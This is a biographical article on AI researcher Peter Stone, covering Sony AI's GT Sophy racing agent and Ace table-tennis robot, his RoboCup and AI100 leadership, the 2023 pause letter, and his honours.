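Stone kept his professorship and called the university his "home base". In UT Austin's *Building Industry Bridges* (2019), Don Fussell, then chair of the computer science department, presented such double appointments as a sign of a leading department. They also address his earlier worry that few experts will remain to train the next generation if companies hire professors away completely.

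In July 2024 Stone became chief scientist of Sony AI. According to Sony AI (2024), the job involves guiding the main projects, mentoring researchers and helping projects work together. He and Wurman also became deputy presidents, with a say in the organisation's technical direction.

### What GT Sophy observes and controls

Sony AI's first major result was GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 game known for its realistic physics. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) published the method in *Nature* as *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

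The agent receives numbers from the game instead of the screen image, including the car's velocity and acceleration, the load on each tyre and how far each tyre is slipping. A stored map supplies 60 points along each edge of the track and 60 along the centre line, covering about the next six seconds of driving, or roughly 330 metres at 200 km/h. The agent also receives the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, in separate lists for those ahead and those behind.

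Ten times a second, the agent chooses two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, and the other sets the accelerator when positive and the brake when negative. Human players can also change gear and adjust the traction control, but the agent cannot.

GT Sophy learns steering, braking and overtaking together in one neural network, whereas the soccer players in Stone's thesis learned their skills one at a time. The game gives GT Sophy exact positions, which a real car would have to estimate from raw sensor readings.

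### The learning algorithm

The researchers called their algorithm quantile regression soft actor-critic, or QR-SAC. It trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, which selects the steering and acceleration. The critic predicts how much reward will follow each action, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predicted reward.

The critic in QR-SAC predicts 32 numbers that describe the range of possible future rewards, from very bad to very good, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average. That range can be wide in racing, where an attempt to overtake may gain a few metres or end in a crash. The actor is still trained to maximize the average, but learning the whole range made training more effective. Without this change, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on Lago Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

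Each prediction moves towards a target built from real experience. In the October 2021 version, the target added up the rewards from seven steps of driving and used the critic only for what came afterwards. Leaving out a small bonus for exploration, the target for the i-th number is

yᵢ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁶r₆ + γ⁷Zᵢ(s₇, a₇),

where r₀ to r₆ are the seven rewards, Zᵢ is the critic's i-th prediction for the situation and action that follow, and γ = 0.9896 makes later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second, a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The keepaway players used one step of real reward at a time, which worked much less well here.

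### Rewards for speed and fair driving

The reward function is a weighted sum of up to eight terms.

| Term | What the agent gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Progress | Gains the distance covered along the centre line, but nothing while off the track |
| Leaving the track | Loses more the longer it is off the track and the faster it goes |
| Hitting a wall | Loses the contact time multiplied by the square of its speed |
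| Tyre slip | Loses more as the tyres slide further from the direction they point |
| Passing | Gains or loses the distance it makes up on, or concedes to, each nearby car |
| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount, whoever is to blame |
| Hitting a car from behind | Loses the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount |

Rewarding progress alone taught the agent to drive fast but not to win, because it could safely follow a quick enough car and still collect plenty of reward. The passing term corrected this by rewarding the agent for gaining on opponents. The agent earned six points, before weighting, for closing the gap to an opponent from ten metres to four, and lost six if the gap grew back to ten, so it could not build up reward by repeatedly dropping back and catching up.

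Fair driving was harder to define. Racing rules allow some accidental contact, and human judges, called stewards, decide who deserves a penalty. The researchers first tried to estimate blame for each collision, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, so the researchers penalised every collision, whoever caused it. On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising this penalty made the agent timid, so they added the term for unsporting collisions there, such as hitting another car from the side on a straight.

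The researchers set the weights by hand and tried many variations, a practice that Stone's work on reward misdesign treats as a warning sign. For the final check, however, test drivers raced against the candidate policies and reported how they behaved, so that check did not depend on the formula.

### Training on PlayStations

The game runs only in real time, so the team collected experience in parallel, with 10 to 20 PlayStations each running up to 20 cars. GT Sophy learned to complete a lap in a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It took at least nine more days, and more than 45,000 hours of driving in total, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times.

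Racing against copies of itself did not prepare the agent to race people. A human may brake slightly earlier than a copy would, and an agent that doesn't expect this will run into the back of the human's car and receive the penalty. The team therefore added older versions of the agent and the game's slower built-in drivers as training opponents. Training only against the built-in drivers made the agent too aggressive, and training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive.

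Some skills also depend on what an opponent happens to do. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car, where there is less air resistance, and then pulls out to overtake. An entire race may pass without a chance to try it. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left. The team took advice from a retired Gran Turismo competitor, set up practice situations with varied starting positions, and made some opponents follow chosen paths.

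All these situations were available from the start and trained the same policy. The agent sometimes lost a skill when too little of the relevant experience came up in training. The team fixed this by storing experience from each kind of situation separately and training on a set share of each. For Sarthe, the team also used an idea from a 2016 paper that Stone co-wrote, turning the moments just before the agent lost control of the car into new practice situations.

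### The races of July and October 2021

On 2 July 2021, three leading players each tried to beat GT Sophy's time on an empty track. They could watch a "ghost" car repeat the agent's lap as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Human lap | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

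Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than the agent's lap that day. He was the only player in the later comparison data for Maggiore who had seen how the agent drove there.

At the same event, four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of Japan's best players: Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. Drivers earned points for their finishing positions in three races, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70.

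Before the rematch on 21 October, the team increased the number of hidden layers in the network from two to four, used seven steps of real rewards in each target instead of five, and improved the training and the mix of opponents. It also made small changes to the inputs and rewards. GT Sophy won 104–52 and took first and second place in all three races. At Sarthe, one copy collided with a human driver in the first bends and fell to last place, but still won. Despite the fairness terms, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

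The result is convincing for these tracks and cars, though each event had only three races. GT Sophy was still weak at tactics. It overtook at the first chance on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent room to pass it again. It also tried to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty.

The contest was also unequal because GT Sophy could see behind itself as clearly as ahead and reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with a commonly quoted 200 to 250 for professional athletes. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still beat the best human laps on Maggiore, so fast reactions do not explain its speed there. These trials took place on an empty track, however, and do not show how much quick reactions helped in close racing.

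The paper describes the work of its 27 authors. Wurman managed the project, and six others led the research and development, including Samuel Barrett, who had developed PLASTIC with Stone. Kitano and Michael Spranger conceived the project. Stone provided executive support and gave technical and research advice. He later co-wrote papers on how to sample stored experience and how to choose which trained policy to use, both problems the project had faced.

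### Later racing agents

GT Sophy became a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7, where people can race against it. Stone also co-authored three follow-up projects, each of which removes something the first agent needed.

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to race without the exact positions of other cars. It drove at champion level in every test. At Sarthe it beat most results by Mikail Hizal, a champion at Gran Turismo world events in 2019 and 2020, but it spent more time in collisions.

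In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Seno and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward function with one that large pretrained AI models write from a person's description of the desired driving. The system produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted as much as possible. People judged that both kinds behaved as requested, but the researchers could not say how close either came to the best possible driving.

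The third project, SPARC (2026), used a single policy to race more than 100 cars it had not been trained on. Sony AI reports that the policy's driving was competitive and stayed stable even with cars that handled very differently from those used in training.

### How Ace plays table tennis

Every race took place inside a game that supplied reliable information, but Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, has to measure a real ball and move a real arm. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot*, by Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, presented Ace in *Nature* in April 2026.

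A ball in expert play can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times a second. Spin bends its flight and changes its bounce, so the robot needs to know both where the ball is and how it is turning. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains how the system handles a shot:

1. Nine ordinary cameras take 200 pictures a second from different angles, and the system combines them to calculate the ball's position.
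2. Three event-based cameras measure its spin. Each pixel in these cameras reports only changes in brightness, with timing finer than a millisecond. Moving mirrors keep the ball in view of a telephoto lens.
3. The position and spin go to the control program. This whole stage of perception takes 10.2 milliseconds, in which a ball at 20 metres per second travels about 20 centimetres.
4. One part of the program picks a type of shot, and a learned policy works out how to play it. The control cycle runs 1,000 times a second, so the swing can change while the ball is in the air.
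5. The arm carries out the movement with two sliding joints and six rotating ones. Because it has only one arm, it tosses the ball from a cup when serving.

The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from shots recorded in human play. The simulator used physical formulas, with learned corrections, to model the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket. For serves, the team searched separately through many possible movements and then tested the most promising ones on the robot.

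### Ace's matches

For the *Nature* paper, Ace played in April 2025 under official competition rules. It won three of its five matches against elite players. These players had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Ace lost both matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, but won one game, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

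Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together won eight that way. Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins up to 450 radians per second. That is about 72 turns a second, less than half the highest rates in the sport.

Ace later played matches that are not part of the paper's evidence. In December 2025 it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of best-of-three matches against eight other professionals between February and April 2026.

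| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

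Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic team silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Ace's wins over Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 31st and 26th in the world, lend some support to her estimate for women. Her estimate for men seems generous, because Ace lost most of its matches to Ryuzaki and all of them to Ono, neither of whom has ever ranked in the men's top 50. All eight players also started with no experience against Ace, and regular opponents might find weaknesses. Shiomi did worse the second time, but one player's results are weak evidence.

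The team had changed much of the robot since the paper. It now used one larger network, instead of switching between several, to play nine types of shot, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. A new reward term favoured moving the arm early towards the point where it would meet the ball. The team also fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kg from the robot's base and cut ball detection time from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

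The new training used shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals. So Ace improved with experience, but engineers chose the shots, rewrote the reward and decided when to retrain. Cogitai had wanted an agent that could do these things itself. Stone still works on that problem, and Sony AI's page *Peter Stone* lists a 2025 paper he co-wrote on learning a series of tasks without losing the ability to do earlier ones.

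### Is the contest equal?

Ace's 12 cameras locate the ball far faster than a human player, with two eyes, can react. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second crosses the table in about 0.14 seconds, so a person has to start moving on a guess based on the opponent's body movements. Ace can wait for better information, and it gives its opponent few cues. Hirano said she could not tell what it was thinking or put it under psychological pressure, as she would with a human opponent.

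Sony AI presents the fast perception as part of the achievement and stresses that Ace plays by the official rules. It also measured the robot's shots and found them about as fast as the professionals' and with less spin, so Ace did not simply overpower them. Wurman and colleagues had similarly argued of GT Sophy that a contest between people and machines can never be entirely fair and that theirs was "fair enough". This is a reasonable defence of Ace as a feat of engineering, but it doesn't show how much of Ace's performance comes from better decisions and how much from seeing the ball sooner. A trial with added delay, like the one for GT Sophy, could help to separate the two.

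Stone compared Ace with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ace has not yet beaten a reigning world number one, so the comparison fits the difficulty of the problem better than it fits the results. Stone also called Ace the first AI system to perceive, reason and act effectively in complex, fast-changing real-world conditions. The paper claims more narrowly that Ace is the first such system, as far as its authors know, to compete with elite table tennis players.

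Peter Dürr, who directs Sony AI's Zürich office, led the project. Stone is listed 48th of the paper's 49 authors, which does not show what he contributed. His duties as chief scientist suggest that he guided and advised the team, as with GT Sophy, rather than building the robot.

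## Leading RoboCup and AI100, honours and public views on AI

Stone was president of the RoboCup Federation, which runs the competition, from 2019 to 2022. He also chaired the panel that wrote the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project on AI and society, and later chaired the committee that oversees the project.

### RoboCup during the pandemic

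The federation had planned its 2020 competition for Bordeaux, with about 3,500 participants and 3,000 robots, but in March of that year it postponed the event to June 2021 because of COVID-19 (RoboCup, 2020). Stone chaired the 2021 event, which the federation held entirely online because the pandemic was continuing. In Sony AI's *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI* (2021), he explained that each league either held its contest in simulation or had teams stream their robots from their own laboratories. This suited the simulation leagues, whose players are programs, but physical robots in separate laboratories could only show their skills and not play against each other.

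Besides soccer, RoboCup has leagues for disaster rescue, household service and industrial work, and a programme for children. Stone told ACM in 2025 that ideas and algorithms often pass from one league to another. He added that the founders of Kiva, Wurman's former company, credit RoboCup with helping to inspire their warehouse robots.

### Beating the human champions by 2050

RoboCup's founders set the goal of building a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. In 2021 Stone compared soccer with games in which computers had already beaten people, such as chess, poker and Go. He argued that soccer needs very different methods, partly for the reasons he had given in his thesis and partly because it is a physical game.

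In June 2025, ACM asked Stone why he thought RoboCup's 2050 goal was achievable. He replied that he was not sure it was and had always seen it as something to aspire to. Professional players were still far more agile than humanoid robots. He also pointed out that such forecasts have been poor. In the 1950s, some people expected computers to beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took several decades. Go programs succeeded much earlier than many expected. He often jokes that the founders chose 2050 because most of them would have retired by then and nobody could blame them for missing the target.

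A year later, on 5 July 2026, two full teams of humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time, at RoboCup in Incheon. B-Human beat HTWK 4–0, and both teams used robots designed by Booster Robotics. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match a major milestone on the way to 2050. It was a large advance on the first humanoid contest, in 2002, when the robots attempted limited challenges instead of a full game. But Stone's doubt was about the gap in agility between robots and professional players, which a match between two robot teams cannot measure.

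### How AI100 works

AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned in 2008 as president of the research society AAAI. The questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a programme that would last at least a century. Stanford accepted the idea in 2014 and launched the project that December.

According to AI100, a standing committee with rotating members frames the questions and recruits a new study panel every five years. The panel, whose members build AI systems or study their effects on society, writes the report. Recent panels have answered a set of standing questions, so readers can compare answers over time.

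Stone led AI100's 2015–16 panel and chaired its standing committee from 2018 to 2023. According to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee held two workshops in 2019 to involve a wider range of scholars, in response to feedback on the first report. Michael Littman, who had worked with Stone on the trading program ATTac-2000, chaired the panel that wrote the 2021 report.

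In Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Stone said the AI100 reports are distinctive because AI insiders write them and because they belong to a series planned to last a century. Insiders are well placed to judge what the technology can do, but they also have a stake in their field's funding and freedom, which is a reason to read their advice on regulation with some care.

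### The 2016 report

The standing committee, whose first chair was the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, had expected to spend several years preparing the first report. Public interest in AI grew so fast that the committee shortened the schedule and recruited Stone to lead the work. Grosz and Stone (2018) acknowledge in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the haste left the 17-member panel less varied in geography and expertise than they had wanted.

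The panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* on 1 September 2016. The report covered the previous 15 years and the next 15 in eight parts of life in a typical North American city: transport, home robots, health care, education, public safety, poorer communities, work and entertainment. Because it focused on city life, it left out military uses of AI.

The panel predicted that AI would probably replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. It also expected new kinds of jobs, but warned that these are harder to imagine than the jobs likely to disappear. It thought society should start addressing the effects on work immediately.

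On regulation, the panel wrote that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake." It still saw a role for governments, and recommended that they acquire much more expertise in AI at every level and that companies adopt good practices. It also wanted AI systems to be open, or at least possible to reverse-engineer, so that academics, officials and journalists could check them for fairness, security and effects on privacy. It added that courts would have to decide whom to hold responsible when an AI system did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

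Stone later worked on some of these problems himself. UT Austin lists him as a founding member of the executive team of Good Systems, the university's research programme on ethical AI. He also co-wrote a 2025 *Nature* paper that presented a public collection of images, gathered with the subjects' consent, for testing whether computer vision systems treat people fairly.

The 2016 panel gave little space to dangers to humanity as a whole. It wrote that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon, or probably even possible. Stone said the panel had consciously decided not to give credence to that fear. According to Grosz and Stone, the panel also gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic, because it wanted to offer a sober account.

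Much of the panel's reasoning depended on AI remaining specialised. The panel wrote that each application needs years of focused research and has to be built carefully for its purpose. Grosz and Stone explained in 2018 that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, although people may assume that the technology behind a self-driving car could do both. They concluded that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction."

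That was a fair description of the products of 2018 but a poor guide to the following years. AI100's third report appeared in November 2026. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) reports that the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's main conclusions, including that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging and that military AI, which the 2016 panel left aside, has become a transformative force in active conflicts. The panel also noted that few people had predicted such progress even five years earlier. The laundry example has held up better than the general claim, since Stone still said in 2025 that affordable, robust robots are very difficult to bring to market.

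The 2016 report reached governments as well as newspapers. Grosz and Stone say it helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

Stone signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, as did Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. The institute, which works on technological risks to humanity, published the letter two weeks after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly.

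Stone's main reason was the speed of development. He told WIRED, for *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that researchers and the public had barely had time to explore the uses and misuses of ChatGPT before GPT-4 arrived. In an Alabama Public Radio interview, *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development*, he mentioned the models' power to change political opinions and the unsettled questions they raise about intellectual property. He compared the situation to going straight from inventing the Model T to a national highway system with cars traveling at 80 miles an hour, before anyone had thought about what rules they would need.

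Stone thought a pause would give governments time to consider regulation and academics time to explain the models to the public. He said people naturally credit these tools with abilities the tools do not have. But he did not expect companies to stop, because their only reason to do so was their developers' consciences. He hoped instead that the letter would make the public more aware of the problem.

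Stone told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He told the radio interviewer that he "would not at all be in favor of stopping research on artificial intelligence." He expected AI to make the world much better if people developed it carefully.

These positions are compatible. A person can want more time to deal with political manipulation and misplaced trust without believing that AI may wipe out humanity. The halt proposed in the letter covered only the training of the most powerful systems, so a signatory could still support research on smaller models, robots and how existing models work. The letter was also consistent with the 2016 panel's warning about poorly informed regulation, since a pause would have given regulators time to learn more.

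However, if each new model arrives before people understand the last one, a single six-month pause only delays the problem. Stone's argument seems to require a lasting rule, such as mandatory testing before each new generation, but he did not propose one in either interview.

Signing the letter also linked Stone to warnings he did not share about AI systems that could replace humans and remake civilisation. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, was also worried about the pace of development, but he asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, as scientists argued over what to demand. Stone evidently thought drawing attention to the pace of development was worth the compromise.

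### Recommendations on safety and governance

Stone returned to these questions a year later with Horvitz and two of his successors at AI100, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, make ten recommendations and argue that the short-term and long-term effects of AI both matter. The following bear most directly on safety and governance:

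- **Understanding:** fund research into what AI systems can do, why large models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and how people can guide and oversee them.
- **Safety and openness:** spend more on making models safe, fair and reliable, and encourage the developers of the largest ones to share their methods and results.
- **Regulation:** use audits and laws to encourage companies to report new capabilities and deal with them.
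- **Disinformation:** develop ways to trace where content comes from, and consider new laws against deception that also protect civil liberties.
- **Diplomacy:** work with all countries, including authoritarian ones, on safety and human rights.
- **Catastrophic outcomes:** study the worst cases scientifically, test defences against them, and pass laws that keep powerful systems out of use if they fail to meet standards of due diligence.

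The last of these goes well beyond the 2016 report, with examples that include AI-designed proteins that help someone create a fast-spreading pathogen, and an irrevocable loss of human control over AI. The pause letter's signatories wanted to stop companies from training more powerful models, whereas Horvitz and colleagues would let companies train them but forbid the release of those that fall short. Such a law would not cover harm that a model causes inside the company before release. Horvitz and colleagues describe their recommendations as broad, and leave open what due diligence requires and who would judge it.

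Stone's part in this article does not necessarily contradict what he had told WIRED. Someone may think a catastrophe unlikely and still want scientists to study it because the damage would be so great. He may also have become more concerned, or accepted some wording to reach a joint text. He has not said publicly which explanation is correct. AAAI (2025) lists him as a member of its presidential panel, but this does not show what he thinks of the risks. The 2024 article is his last known statement on catastrophic risk, and his view of later proposals to slow AI development is unknown.

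### The jobs forecast ten years on

In June 2025, ACM asked Stone whether his views on jobs had changed since 2016. He said that some details might have, but most of what the panel wrote still held up. He quoted its prediction about tasks and jobs, and a passage on the fear that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation. The panel had called that outcome "highly unlikely", but expected AI to move gradually into almost every kind of work and reduce the need for human labour.

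The panel expected gradual change partly because it believed every application would need years of separate work. General-purpose models weaken that argument, because many industries can use the same model. In 2025, Stone gave a different reason to expect gradual change. He thought each industry would need most or all of the next ten years to make full use of the generative AI that already existed, because AI experts and industry specialists would have to design the applications together.

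In 2026, the AI Index, a yearly survey that began as an offshoot of AI100, found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% in the previous year, while the number of older developers grew. TechCentral.ie's *Robot Reading*, which reports this, also gives productivity gains from AI of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. AI is not certain to be the cause of the job losses, because young developers may also have lost work for other reasons, such as a general fall in hiring.

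If AI did cause much of the fall, replacing tasks can eliminate more jobs than the 2016 wording suggests. Suppose a company employs ten junior programmers who spend half their time on routine code, and an AI system takes over all of it. The occupation would still exist, but the remaining work would fill only five posts, so half of these programmers could lose their jobs unless cheaper software led customers to order more of it.

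Economy-wide evidence still favours gradual change. According to Constantin, AI100's 2026 panel found that AI's economic effects did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The 2016 panel's forecast is also hard to disprove, because the panel put no numbers on "near term" or "gradually". Its prediction about a single generation runs to around 2040, so evidence from 2026 cannot settle it.

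### Honours

Stone's awards cover research, teaching and applied work. He is a fellow of AAAI, ACM, IEEE (a society of engineers) and AAAS (the American Association for the Advancement of Science). Each society gives this honorary title to members with distinguished records.

| Year | Honour | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Allen Newell Medal | Excellence in research |
| 2003 | National Science Foundation CAREER award | A long-term research plan, in his case on learning agents with teammates and opponents |
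| 2004 | Office of Naval Research Young Investigator | Early-career research, in his case on machine learning for physical robots |
| 2007 | IJCAI Computers and Thought Award | Outstanding work by a young AI researcher, every two years |
| 2008 | Fulbright award | International academic exchange |
| 2008 | Guggenheim Fellowship | A strong record of scholarship and the promise of more |
| 2012 | AAAI Fellow | Contributions to AI |
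| 2013 | Regents' Outstanding Teaching Award | Teaching in the University of Texas System |
| 2014 | Academy of Distinguished Teachers | Teaching at UT Austin |
| 2016 | ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award | Influential research on agents |
| 2018 | IEEE Fellow | Contributions to engineering and technology |
| 2018 | AAAS Fellow | Contributions to science |
| 2021 | ACM Fellow | Contributions to computing |
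| 2024 | ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award | Contributions to the theory and practice of AI |

He also holds a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for promising early-career scientists. UT Austin lists the fellowship without a year. The Fulbright and Guggenheim foundations supported his year as a visiting professor at the Hebrew University and Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

In ACM SIGAI's *Peter Stone (2016 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024), the selection committee praised Stone's work on reinforcement learning, traffic and trading agents. It singled out the growing influence of ad hoc teamwork as a new area of research, and also mentioned his teams' competition victories.

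Stone has received two awards named after Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research. He received the first, a medal, in 1997, while he was still a doctoral student. The second, the ACM-AAAI award for 2024, recognised his work on reinforcement learning, multiagent systems, robotics and transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned in one task to learn another. But Perry (2025), in *ACM Recognizes Peter Stone’s Impact on AI, Intelligent Robotics, and Autonomous Agents*, announced the award on 1 May 2025, and Stone lists it under 2025 in his timeline.
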